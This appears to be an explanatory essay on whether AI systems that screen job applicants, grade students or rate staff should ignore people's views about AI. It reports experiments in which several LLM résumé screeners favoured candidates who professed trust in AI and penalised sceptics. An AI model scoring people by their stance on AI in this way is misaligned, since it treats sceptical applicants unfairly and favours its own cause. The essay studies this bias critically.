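# Whether AI evaluators should treat a person's views about AI as irrelevant

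## What AI evaluators judge and what counts as a view about AI

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or selects people, or scores work that a person's prospects depend on. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, assess interview candidates and rate staff, and schools and universities use them to propose grades. Many of the people being evaluated have opinions about AI, which they express in cover letters, essays, interview answers and public posts. Some trust AI and want more of it, while others doubt it, fear it or refuse to use it.

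Should an AI evaluator treat these opinions as irrelevant, much as it should treat an applicant's race or sex? The question resembles older ones about fairness in hiring, except that these opinions are about the kind of system doing the judging. Researchers have begun to measure whether evaluators favour people who trust AI, and in some places the law protects some objections to AI.

### What the systems do

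Hiring is the most familiar use. The European Commission's *Employment*, a guide to how the EU's AI Act applies at work, describes a tool that scores applicants' answers in an online assessment on their language and substance. The resulting ranking determines who gets an interview. In education, the Commission's examples are software that proposes grades for exams counting towards a final mark and software that reviews applications for admission. AI can also review performance without a test. In one of the Commission's cases, a law firm's system combines billing hours, turnaround times, speed in answering emails and participation in voluntary activities such as training into a score that determines which lawyers get which clients.

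*AI recruiter screens* (St.Dic and Chandrasekhar, 2026) describes how AI interviews work at Zapier, which makes automation software. After an initial application review, most candidates are either rejected or invited to a structured 15- to 20-minute conversation with an AI interviewer. The system produces a transcript, video clips, a summary and a score, and a recruiter reviews all of it before anyone advances. Zapier ran roughly 250 of these interviews in its pilot. Candidates could opt out without penalty, and between 35% and 81% opted in, depending on the role.

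Estimates of how common such systems are vary with who runs the survey and who answers it. SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed more than 1,700 HR professionals in December 2025 and reported in *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. That share includes tools for scheduling interviews and placing job adverts, which don't evaluate anyone. Companies that sell to recruiters or job-seekers report much higher numbers. Greenhouse, a vendor of hiring software, found that 52% of employers in five countries already used structured AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). The résumé company Resume Genius found that 87% of hiring managers used AI in at least one part of recruitment, according to *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon,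 2026). Adoption may have grown between the surveys, but they also asked different questions. For example, a manager who uses a chatbot only to write job adverts could count towards the 87%.

A person often reviews the AI's result, but this is a limited safeguard against bias. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people to pick candidates for 16 kinds of job with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when the recommendations were neutral or absent, but followed the AI's picks around 90% of the time when the recommendations were severely biased. The participants were online panel members in an experiment, and the bias concerned race rather than opinion. Still, reviewers would probably be no quicker to notice a bias against people who distrust chatbots.

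### View, competence and conduct

Suppose an applicant writes in a cover letter, "I use AI for first drafts, but I check every figure myself, because these tools make things up and a person should answer for the result." This sentence combines a view about AI, a claim to be competent with it and a description of how the applicant uses it.

A view about AI is what a person believes or feels about AI, its makers or its proper use. Here the writer believes that AI tools invent things and that responsibility belongs with people. AI competence is the ability to use AI well, which includes checking its output. The writer's habit of checking figures is some evidence of this competence. AI conduct is what a person does about AI, such as using it, as the writer does for drafts, refusing to use it or campaigning against it.

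People's views about AI often don't match how they use it. An enthusiast can use it carelessly. Someone whose job requires AI can use it expertly every day while wishing that nobody had built it. Turning down an AI interview is also conduct, but the reason might be a conviction, a bad internet connection or a preference for talking to a human.

Zapier's hiring criteria give the same label to views about AI, missing evidence of competence, and conduct. In the rubric that the company announced in 2025, applicants who were "Resistant to AI tools or skeptical of value" were placed in the lowest of four levels, labelled "Unacceptable". Lau (2026), in *How to measure your AI fluency*, gives a fuller list of signs for that level: scepticism about AI's usefulness, curiosity with no concrete examples of use, and avoidance out of uncertainty, discomfort or ethical concerns. Scepticism is a view, having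 no examples is missing evidence of competence, and avoidance on ethical grounds is conduct motivated by a view.

Lau was writing for people who want to assess themselves, and adds that the rubric is not a pass/fail test and that the lowest level does not reflect a lack of ability. Zapier does, however, set a minimum for new hires. Its revised criteria, in *One year later* (2026), separate skill from attitude more clearly. They divide AI fluency into mindset, strategy, building and accountability, and accountability includes catching errors before work goes out. But "AI mindset" still counts, and a human or an AI may conduct the initial screen, one of the stages at which Zapier measures fluency. If mindset means attitude, an AI interviewer may help to score how an applicant feels about AI.

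Some statements about AI can't be sorted into either opinion or skill. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, wrote a sceptical profile for experiments in which large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) screened résumés. The sceptic knows AI well, finds it useful but error-prone without strict oversight, and argues for manual verification and for keeping decisions with people. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that talk of human oversight can both express a stance and show an ability to supervise AI that a job may need. They designed their scoring form to keep attitude out of the total, but even this form put a candidate's stance and the evidence of AI competence into a single field. An evaluator that discards the sceptic's whole statement as opinion loses evidence of skill, while one that counts the whole statement also counts the opinion.

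### Kinds of view

People's views about AI can involve trust, doubt, fear or moral objection, which the labels "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" don't distinguish. People who trust AI's output believe its answers are usually right and safe to act on. People who doubt its abilities believe it cannot do some task well, a belief that may be sound for one task and out of date for another. Fears about its dangers range from lost jobs to the loss of human control over very capable systems. People who object morally to using AI think it would be wrong however good the result, perhaps because of how developers obtained the writing and images they trained it on.

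People also have opinions about AI companies, and these opinions may be based more on a company's politics or treatment of workers than on its technology. Some people also have beliefs about AI's moral status, meaning whether an AI system could have experiences or interests that give people duties towards it.

These views do not fall on a single scale. Many people fear AI because they rate its abilities highly. Someone who admires the tools can despise the company that sells them, and someone who suspects that AI systems can suffer may avoid them for reasons unrelated to error rates. This limits what any single experiment can establish. Mao and colleagues varied trust, and they note that other attitudes also matter in practice, including enthusiasm, familiarity and a preference for human oversight. How an evaluator treats people who distrust AI's output is at best indirect evidence of how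 it treats people who object to AI on principle.

### The swap test

An irrelevant attribute is a fact about a person that should not change the evaluation when everything relevant stays the same. The swap test makes this exact: take an application, change only that fact, and compare the scores. Write *s*(*q*, *v*) for the score of an application with job-relevant content *q* and view *v*. The evaluator treats the view as irrelevant if

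*s*(*q*, *v*) = *s*(*q*, *v*′)

for every *q* and every pair of views *v* and *v*′. Many AI systems give slightly different scores to the same text on different runs, so in practice the equality has to hold on average.

Two versions of an application that differ only in the attribute under test form a counterfactual pair. Mao and colleagues used such pairs in their main experiment. They took 566 real résumés that did not mention AI and had a model rewrite only the self-introduction to express a particular stance on AI. They instructed the model to keep every original fact and stay within 20% of the original length. Screening models then chose between two versions of the same person's résumé. The U.S. Supreme Court described a similar test of causation in *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), a sex discrimination case, in which a court changes one fact and asks whether the result would have been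 different.

The swap test cannot determine which attributes are irrelevant. A pilot's score should change if good eyesight is swapped for bad, because the job requires good eyesight. The tester has to decide what a job requires before comparing scores. The tester also has to decide what changing "only that fact" means. If changing a person's view would normally change how they work, the tester must choose whether to let the work change as well.

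An applicant's opinion can still affect the result after the sentence stating it is deleted, because other information can act as a proxy. A proxy is a permitted piece of information that reveals an attribute the evaluator is meant to ignore. The European Commission describes background-check tools that flag "controversial online activity", and a campaigner's posts about AI could plausibly trigger one. If the law firm's voluntary training happened to be in AI tools, a lawyer who skipped it on principle would lose points under the firm's system without ever having expressed an opinion.

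### Four applicants for one job

Suppose a hospital uses an AI evaluator to rank four applicants for a payroll manager job. They are equally qualified in the payroll work itself, with the same experience, knowledge of tax and pay rules, and record of accuracy.

- Applicant A wants to automate the work with AI.
- Applicant B uses AI but checks its output by hand, and wants people to make the decisions.
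- Applicant C refuses, on grounds of conscience, to use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.
- Applicant D uses AI at work and campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, meaning the development of the most capable general-purpose systems.

A's application shows trust in AI and a plan, but it doesn't show whether A would catch the software's mistakes, and a missed payroll mistake can leave a nurse unpaid. B gives an opinion and evidence of competence. C's view and conduct are hard to separate, and how much they matter depends on whether the hospital's payroll work requires generative AI. D acts at work as many colleagues do, and D's campaigning is a different kind of conduct.

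Ranking A above B does not by itself show that the evaluator is biased against B's opinions, because A and B also work differently. A proper swap would keep B's manual checks and change only the belief. In one version B thinks that a person must always decide, and in the other B expects the checks to become unnecessary within a few years. For C, the tester could keep the refusal and change the reason from conscience to a bad experience with an earlier tool. For D, the tester could replace the campaign for a halt with an equally prominent campaign for faster development and change nothing else.

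People disagree about whether an evaluator should use such information. Some favor viewpoint neutrality, which means that a decision must not depend on which side of a question a person takes, so the evaluator would ignore all four applicants' opinions. Others would count a view when it is relevant to the work, as A's trust in AI might be if the payroll manager has to catch the software's errors. Others would let the employer decide, since the hospital bears the consequences of whom it hires. And some would have a person make the decision instead of an AI system, a position with considerable public sympathy in Britain. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* (2026) reports that 64% of people in a YouGov poll there rejected the use of AI to filter job applications.

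## The case for ignoring views about AI

The strictest form of viewpoint neutrality requires an AI evaluator to give no weight to a person's views about AI, whatever the job. The evaluator may still score AI competence, and may consider AI conduct where the work calls for it. The hospital could test whether applicant B catches payroll errors, but B's belief that people should make the decisions would not affect the evaluation. Five arguments of varying strength support this position.

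### Judging one's own cause

An applicant who writes that chatbots make things up is describing the kind of system that will score the sentence. The connection is closer if the applicant criticises the company that built the evaluator. Legal systems have long held that nobody should judge their own case. The rule appears in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, and Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, quotes two reasons for it from Thomas Hobbes. The first is that people act for their own benefit, so they judge their own disputes badly. The second is that even a fair-minded party has no special right to be the judge, because the other side could claim the same right.

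Under English law, a judge can have a cause of their own in a case without a financial stake. This matters for a model, which seems to have no such cause because it owns no shares, earns no salary and loses nothing if a hospital hires someone who dislikes chatbots. In 1998 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, was not immune from arrest. Amnesty International had joined the case to argue for that result. The Lords set the decision aside after it emerged that Lord Hoffmann, one of the three in the majority, was an unpaid director of a charity that Amnesty controlled. Neither Amnesty nor the charity stood to gain money. Lord Browne-Wilkinson (1999) reasoned that the rule against judging one's own cause also applies when a decision would promote a cause in which the judge is involved together with one of the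 parties. Lord Goff added that the outcome did not depend on Hoffmann holding any view about Pinochet's extradition.

Goff's point is useful here because it is unclear whether a model holds views at all. Still, Browne-Wilkinson warned against overstating the decision, which depended on a judge's formal role in an organisation allied to a party. The maker of an AI evaluator is not a party to a job application, and the model is not one of the maker's directors. But the maker has an interest in AI's reputation and sales, and it chose how to train the model. That is a reason for suspicion, though hardly for automatic disqualification.

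American courts have a test for this kind of suspicion. According to the legal publisher Justia's page on *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), a coal executive spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to West Virginia's highest court, shortly before his company appealed a $50 million verdict there. Benjamin refused three times to withdraw, and the state court overturned the verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the situation might tempt an average judge not to "hold the balance nice, clear and true", rather than whether Benjamin was in fact biased, and ruled that he should have stepped aside.

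Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that a mere probability of bias is too vague a standard. His objection has less force for AI evaluators, because a tester can run thousands of counterfactual pairs and measure any bias, whether it comes from the maker's interests, the training text or an accident. Such bias would not be surprising, since earlier research that Mao and colleagues review suggests models favour text resembling their own. An evaluator's assurance that it is fair should count for little. Bassett and Perschbacher (2014), in *Perceptions of Justice*, point out that judges are almost always the first to rule on their own bias, and often the last, although people are poor at judging their own conduct.

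Vermeule nevertheless calls the own-cause rule a misleading half-truth. Sometimes no impartial decision-maker exists, and then one has to compare the biases of the alternatives. Hiring seems to be such a case, because recruiters have opinions about AI too, and a recruiter who fears losing the job to software has a more direct stake than the software does. Impartiality also costs money. In Vermeule's example, players in local tennis tournaments call their own lines in the early rounds because referees are expensive. Both players have a reason to be fair because each makes some of the calls, but this check is missing in hiring, where the applicant makes none of them.

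Defenders of neutrality can keep the AI evaluator and exclude people's views about AI from the evaluation, which is a better answer than looking for an impartial judge. The evaluation loses little useful information if those views are poor evidence of how well someone will do the job.

### Disagreement among informed people

Well-informed people have reached very different conclusions about AI, which weakens the case for treating a person's view as a sign of good or bad judgement. An employer who does so assumes that a sensible person would have reached the right conclusion by now. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two opposing sides. The people pictured with the guide include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Fei-Fei Li, Dario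 Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and David Sacks, the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Hinton and Gebru both used to do AI research at Google. Hinton has warned that AI could escape human control, whereas Gebru has argued that such warnings draw attention away from harm that AI already does.

When people with good judgement disagree about AI, a person's view is weaker evidence of their judgement. Suppose that half of all applicants have good judgement, and that 30% of them share a particular doubt about AI, compared with 35% of the other applicants. An evaluator who learns that an applicant has the doubt should lower its estimate that the applicant has good judgement from 50% to about 46%. If the doubt were equally common in both groups, the estimate should not change. A short work sample would usually be far more informative.

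Expert disagreement does not make every opinion reasonable. Experts disagree about whether AI will escape control, but much less about whether it can draft a letter. An applicant who insists in late 2026 that AI cannot write working code is wrong, and probably hasn't checked recently. Under the strict position, this can count as a gap in knowledge, which the employer can test for by asking every applicant what a given tool can and can't do. An enthusiast who thinks the tool never invents a figure would lose marks on the same test. This works for claims that someone can check, but less well for forecasts, such as whether payroll software will still need human review in two years, so the evaluator would have to abstain from judging those.

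### Losing the people who catch errors

Favouring people who trust AI could also make an organisation worse at noticing when AI is wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so they could control the errors. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a six-question survey on their attitudes to AI and automation.

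People with less favourable attitudes towards AI were more accurate because they let fewer errors through. Attitude predicted performance better than demographic factors did, and the pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. However, the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait could explain part of the difference. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, although the bonus was only 75 pence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, uses the experiment to illustrate automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, company boards made up of AI-trusting members also approved more flawed proposals.

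The sceptics in this experiment also rejected more correct figures. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm even after seeing evidence that it outperforms them. According to the review, over-reliance is often the more dangerous error. But which group is more accurate depends on how often the AI is wrong.

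Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches a larger share of the errors than someone who trusts AI, by a margin *c*, and wrongly rejects a larger share of the correct outputs, by a margin *f*. The sceptic is more accurate overall when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Beck and colleagues scored people on seven tables, four of which contained a wrong figure. With so many errors, sceptics are more accurate overall as long as *c*, the extra share of errors they catch, is more than three-quarters of *f*, the extra share of correct figures they wrongly flag. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, *c* would have to be more than 19 times *f*. The sceptics' advantage in raw accuracy should therefore shrink as AI improves, and it could reverse. But raw accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and in payroll a missed error usually does more harm than a false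 alarm, which may take only a few minutes to clear up.

A more awkward problem for the strict position is that if sceptics really are better at checking, their scepticism is relevant, and perhaps an employer should favour it. Beck and colleagues themselves recommend measuring relevant attitudes in work that combines people and AI. The best reply is that an employer can measure checking directly, by giving applicants a batch of AI output with planted errors and counting both the errors they catch and the correct items they reject. An employer with that result has little need to know how the applicant feels about AI. Without such a test, this argument supports not rewarding trust more strongly than it supports ignoring attitudes altogether.

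### One model for many employers

A recruiter who is biased against AI sceptics can turn them away from one firm, but an AI evaluator with the same bias may screen applicants for hundreds. Researchers call many firms' reliance on the same system algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that it can lower the quality of hiring even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces and no unexpected shock occurs.

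The model has two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own evaluator, it gets an independent ranking of the pool. This is valuable if, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list. The proof assumes this condition.

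The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If one firm uses it, the other does better with its own evaluator, because of the fresh look. Now raise the algorithm's accuracy until the other firm is indifferent between the two methods. Write *U*<sub>H</sub> for the expected value of the person a firm hires with its human evaluator when it goes first. Write *U*<sub>AH</sub> for the value when it goes second, after a rival that used the algorithm, and *U*<sub>HH</sub> for the value when it goes second after a rival that used a human evaluator. The total value of the two hires is then

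both use the algorithm: *U*<sub>H</sub> + *U*<sub>AH</sub>

both use human evaluators: *U*<sub>H</sub> + *U*<sub>HH</sub>.

The first line holds because the firm is indifferent. The second total is larger because the proof also assumes that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate than this, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

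This theorem is about the quality of hires, not fairness to applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan also note that a shared algorithm could lock particular people out of the market, which is the greater worry for someone with an unpopular opinion. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) calls this outcome homogenisation: the same people get bad results from many systems. Suppose a qualified sceptic applies to ten employers and has a 50% chance of rejection at each. If the employers use ten evaluators that err independently, the chance that all ten reject the sceptic is about one in a thousand. If they all use one evaluator that always repeats its verdict, the chance is one in two.

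Other theoretical work is more reassuring about the market as a whole. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), applicants on average end up at firms they like better when the firms share an evaluator, although the effect on each applicant depends on their true value. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest at worst if firms can choose rationally whether to adopt the shared system. It adds that a shared score could combine many algorithms, and that the chance of hiring only the best candidates approaches certainty as the number of algorithms grows.

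However, the average can be good even if one group loses every time. Combining algorithms also removes only the errors that differ between them. If each algorithm scores a sceptic of true quality *x* at *x* − *b* plus some random error, where *b* is a shared penalty, then the average over many algorithms approaches *x* − *b*, because only the random errors cancel out. A shared penalty is plausible because all seven models that Mao and colleagues tested, from four companies, disadvantaged the sceptical version of a résumé. An employer might therefore switch supplier and still have the same bias. When the models compared different candidates, though, the effect of stance was limited relative to real differences in qualifications. A shared penalty would probably do most harm to sceptics near the cut-off, and strong candidates would often get through.

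### Professed enthusiasm and the need for symmetry

If employers reward enthusiasm for AI, applicants have a reason to profess it. Anyone who read Zapier's 2025 rubric could see that it put scepticism in the lowest level. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants trust AI and 40 do not. If half of the 40 feign enthusiasm, a quarter of the 80 enthusiastic applications are insincere, and only the 20 honest sceptics are penalised. If all 40 feign it, the employer cannot tell who trusts AI. Beck and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking about attitudes in a separate survey, with no job at stake. The link they found between attitude and performance might not hold for attitudes professed in cover letters.

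The effect could reach beyond job applications. A teacher who expects a background-check tool to flag old posts about AI has a reason not to criticise AI in public. This is an inference from incentives, and it is hard to guess how many people would keep quiet.

Applicants who exaggerate their enthusiasm for AI can distort a public debate, unlike those who exaggerate their love of teamwork. People are still arguing about how to use and regulate AI, and they need to hear from those who have seen it fail at work. Recruiters deal with exaggeration about teamwork by discounting what everybody claims and asking for examples. But an employer who asks for examples of good AI use is testing competence, which the strict position allows.

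To remove the incentive, the rule has to be symmetric: praise of AI earns nothing and criticism costs nothing. A ban on penalising critics would not be enough, because applicants compete for places. If a critic has 80 points and an enthusiast has 78, a three-point bonus for enthusiasm decides who gets the last interview, even though the evaluator deducted nothing from the critic. Silence has to be safe too, or applicants with nothing to say about AI would need to invent something. In the notation of the swap test,

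*s*(*q*, praise) = *s*(*q*, criticism) = *s*(*q*, silence).

A bonus for critics would be no better, since it would encourage people to fake doubt. A fixed deduction for praise would not work either, because models do not all have the same bias. Mao and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred résumés that openly expressed trust in AI to neutral ones that described practical use of it, while Gemini-3-Flash preferred the neutral ones. A deduction that corrected GPT-4o's bias would make Gemini-3-Flash's worse.

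Courts have looked for a similar balance when a defendant insults the judge. In *Mayberry v. Pennsylvania* (Douglas, 1971), a man defending himself at trial called the judge a "hatchet man for the State" and a "stumbling dog", among other things, and the judge sentenced him to between 11 and 22 years for contempt. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a different judge had to try the contempt charges, because nobody so cruelly slandered is likely to stay detached. Douglas, writing for the Court, also quoted an earlier opinion by Chief Justice Taft, who thought that a judge must banish any impulse to reprisal but should not "bend backward" into leniency. An evaluator that gave critics of AI extra points to look fair would make the mistake Taft described.

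### When a view changes the work

The Supreme Court sent Mayberry's courtroom behaviour to another judge rather than excusing it. The strict position likewise allows evaluators to consider conduct, so its defenders have to concede that evaluators may consider applicant C's refusal, on grounds of conscience, to use generative AI.

If the hospital can run its payroll without generative AI, C's refusal makes no difference to the work and the evaluator can ignore it. But if the hospital answers hundreds of pay queries a week with a generative tool and has no other way to handle them, C would be unwilling to do part of the job. The evaluator would then have to count the refusal, though it could still ignore C's reason. Neutrality guarantees that C scores the same as an equally qualified applicant who refuses because an earlier tool kept getting tax codes wrong. C may find this weak protection,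 since it rules out a penalty for the belief but allows one for acting on it.

The position also has to account for future refusals. An applicant who writes that using generative AI is always wrong gives the hospital some evidence of how they would act in the job, which an evaluator loses by discarding the statement as opinion. The hospital could recover that evidence by asking all applicants whether they would do the listed tasks with the tools provided, and scoring only the answer. But someone first has to decide which tools the job requires. If the hospital requires daily use of generative AI for work that a spreadsheet does equally well, it excludes C without mentioning anyone's beliefs, and a rule that covers only opinions would not prevent this.

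## The case for counting views that bear on the work

A less strict position also treats views about AI as irrelevant by default, but lets the evaluator count a view when the job makes it evidence of how well the applicant would perform. Supporters think the strict rule sometimes throws away useful information. For example, someone hiring a person to inspect AI systems for faults would presumably like to know if an applicant believes these systems hardly ever have any.

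### The relevance test

A view should count if a human expert in the job, evaluating in the AI's place, would want to know it. For the hospital's vacancy, that expert could be an experienced payroll director reading the applications on paper. The AI evaluator should ignore any opinion the director would skip over.

Imagining a human reader in place of the AI evaluator deals with the suspicion that it is judging a matter in which it has a stake, since a payroll director would take "these tools make things up" as an ordinary remark about software. Mao and colleagues don't regard every preference for AI-friendly applicants as unfair, because AI-friendly language may be a sign of adaptability or familiarity with new tools. They recommend that future research use expert judgements of relevance to tell fair preferences from unfair ones.

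A view counts only if the expert would want to know it as evidence about the work. A payroll director might be curious about an applicant's politics, or prefer the company of people who like new software, but neither is a reason to count a view. So the test doesn't remove the expert's own bias, although it does remove a bias that an AI might have.

The idea can be put more exactly. Write *P*(good | *q*, *v*) for the chance that an applicant would do the job well, given job-relevant content *q* and view *v*. The view is evidence of performance if

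*P*(good | *q*, *v*) ≠ *P*(good | *q*, *v*′)

for some pair of views *v* and *v*′. Because *q* is on both sides, relevance depends on what else the employer knows. A view may be informative about a stranger and nearly worthless once the stranger has taken a good test. When the two chances do differ, the scores may differ as well, but by no more than the difference in the chances justifies.

### Four applicants and four jobs

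Suppose applicants A to D each apply for four jobs and are equally qualified for the ordinary work of each. The table shows what an expert would want to know.

| Job | A: wants to automate the work | B: checks AI by hand, wants people to decide | C: refuses generative AI | D: uses AI, campaigns for a halt to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll manager | Competence: would A catch errors? | Competence: how well does B check? | Conduct, if the work needs generative AI | Nothing |
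| AI policy adviser | Little | Opinion, if the employer has a position to promote | Competence: does C understand the systems? | Opinion or conduct, depending on the employer |
| Auditor of AI systems | Competence: would A look hard for faults? | Competence: how well does B check? | Conduct, if the systems are generative | Conduct, if D would audit a frontier developer |
| Chef | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing in most kitchens | Nothing |

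For the payroll job, a test with planted errors would answer the questions about A and B. B's belief that people should make the decisions could matter if the hospital lets software release payments without a person's approval. Even then, the payroll director would mainly want to know whether B would follow the procedure.

Opinion matters most for the policy adviser. A politician who wants a halt to frontier AI, and needs someone to argue for it, could reasonably prefer D to an equally able applicant who thinks a halt would be a disaster, just as one who wants faster development could reasonably prefer the other applicant. But a government department that serves whichever party is in power needs an adviser who can fairly present the case for a policy they dislike. The department can test that skill by asking every applicant to write such a case. D's campaigning might still be a problem if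 it leads ministers to doubt the advice, but an equally prominent campaigner for faster development would raise the same doubt.

Scepticism alone doesn't qualify someone as an auditor, because an auditor who assumes that every system is faulty will report faults that don't exist. The expert would therefore want to know how accurate the applicant is. C's refusal is a serious obstacle to auditing a chatbot, which C could hardly examine without using it, but not to auditing a credit-scoring model that generates nothing. D's campaign bears on independence if the job is to audit a frontier developer, but not if it is to audit payroll software.

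People can easily see that a chef's views about AI have little bearing on the job, but models apparently find this harder. When Mao and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's choices by job category, its preferences pointed in broadly the same direction across categories, even for chefs and fitness workers. A kitchen that orders ingredients with AI might have some use for a chef who knows the tools. But if the model had been responding to what each job needs, its preference should have been concentrated in jobs where AI is central.

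### What employers ask for

Employers have been adding AI to their evaluation criteria, which gives some idea of what they consider relevant. Richard Landers, an organisational psychologist at the University of Minnesota, told VKTR that if AI is central to a person's role, it becomes central to evaluating their performance. Some employers have gone further by applying one expectation to nearly everyone. Meta announced in November 2025 that performance reviews would assess employees' "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine (2025), and the policy was fully in effect by February, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026).

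Some of these criteria concern conduct. The HR platform Remote gave its roughly 2,000 employees five paid hours to take an AI course and told them that anyone who skipped it would not get "meeting expectations" in their review. The chief executive said everybody took it (Royle, 2026, *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI*). An employee who thinks AI is a disaster could meet this requirement by completing the course. Other criteria concern results. The marketing-software company Omnisend planned raises of 2% to 4% for outstanding AI users, judged partly on how much time and money they saved and how widely colleagues adopted their methods (Munis, 2026, *‘I’m not going to force you’*).

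The cybersecurity company Mimecast is harder to classify. It gives no credit for time saved and ties bonuses partly to company results. But *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that Tim Seamans, Mimecast's vice president of AI acceleration, said employees who don't lean into an "AI-native mindset" would trend towards under-delivering in their reviews. He may have meant this as a prediction, since he also said the company's targets are almost unachievable without rethinking the work around AI. If so, managers don't need to score anyone's mindset, because the results will show who is right. If managers do score it, a sceptic who meets every target by other means could still lose marks. Mimecast also has AI agents that send managers regular reports on each employee's AI use, so part of the evidence already comes from an AI.

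Counting how much people use AI also has problems. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Fewer than 15% had tried the assistant before the quota, which got another 31% to start in its first month. But 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries, and 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

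The company later halved the quota, and its branches did so at different times, which let the researchers compare them. Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of that drop came from repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. An evaluator that scored these employees by query count would have rewarded some of them for wasting time.

Monitoring can also reduce AI use. For a field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less, and performed worse, when their reliance on the AI was visible to an evaluator who could influence whether they got more work. They feared that heavy reliance would look like a lack of confidence in their own judgement. Recorded AI use therefore partly reflects what workers think the evaluator wants to see, which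 makes it a poor measure of their competence and an even poorer measure of their views about AI.

### Whether attitudes predict performance

The relevance test depends on what an expert would want to know, and experts can be wrong about what predicts good work. Few studies have linked attitudes to AI with job performance, and none of those discussed here compared what applicants wrote about AI with how they later did the job.

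The best evidence for favouring people who accept AI comes from *Psychological adaptation to generative AI in service work* (Li, Ou and Wang, 2026), which surveyed 890 pairs of employees and supervisors in Chinese service companies. Employees rated how useful, easy and manageable they found generative AI, and three months later their supervisors rated their service. The correlation was 0.48, which is high for an attitude and means that acceptance accounted for about 23% of the variation in the ratings. But employees' tendency to think about the future had a higher correlation with the ratings, at 0.56, and including it in the analysis cut the estimated direct link between acceptance and performance by about half. All the employees already used generative AI at work, so the study cannot show how people who refuse it would perform. Finding a tool useful is also different from trusting its output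 or approving of its makers.

The benefit may also vary with the job. *Employees’ Trust in AI and Innovative Behavior* found that trust in AI predicted innovative behaviour at work, but not among people in highly complex jobs.

Studies of over-reliance mostly point the other way. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to say whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from people, and half of the predictions were wrong. Participants with fewer negative feelings about AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. This pattern appeared only among those told that the predictions came from an AI, which suggests that it had something to do with trusting AI rather than with eyesight or effort. Agreement with positive statements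 about AI, however, made no significant difference.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary work in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). They surveyed 319 people who used AI at least weekly, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). Participants reported thinking less critically about a task when they had more confidence in generative AI, and more critically when they had more confidence in their own ability. They were describing their own thinking, though, and may have misremembered it.

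Scepticism about AI can do harm too. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The doctors kept to their own judgement in about 86% of the cases where they should have, but switched to the AI's answer in only about 10% of the cases where that would have helped. More trust might have helped these doctors, at least with a reliable system.

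*The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* found no significant correlation between people's trust in AI or attitudes to it and how much a ChatGPT label changed their acceptance of answers or their accuracy. The research is also limited. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, identified six studies that treated the problem specifically as over-reliance.

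An employer therefore can't assume that enthusiasts or sceptics will be better workers. Most employers need what is usually called appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Trust is at best an indirect sign of this ability. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* describes a test of judgement for organisations that uses a better criterion: whether people's reliance changes appropriately with the quality of the advice.

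### How a test changes the value of a view

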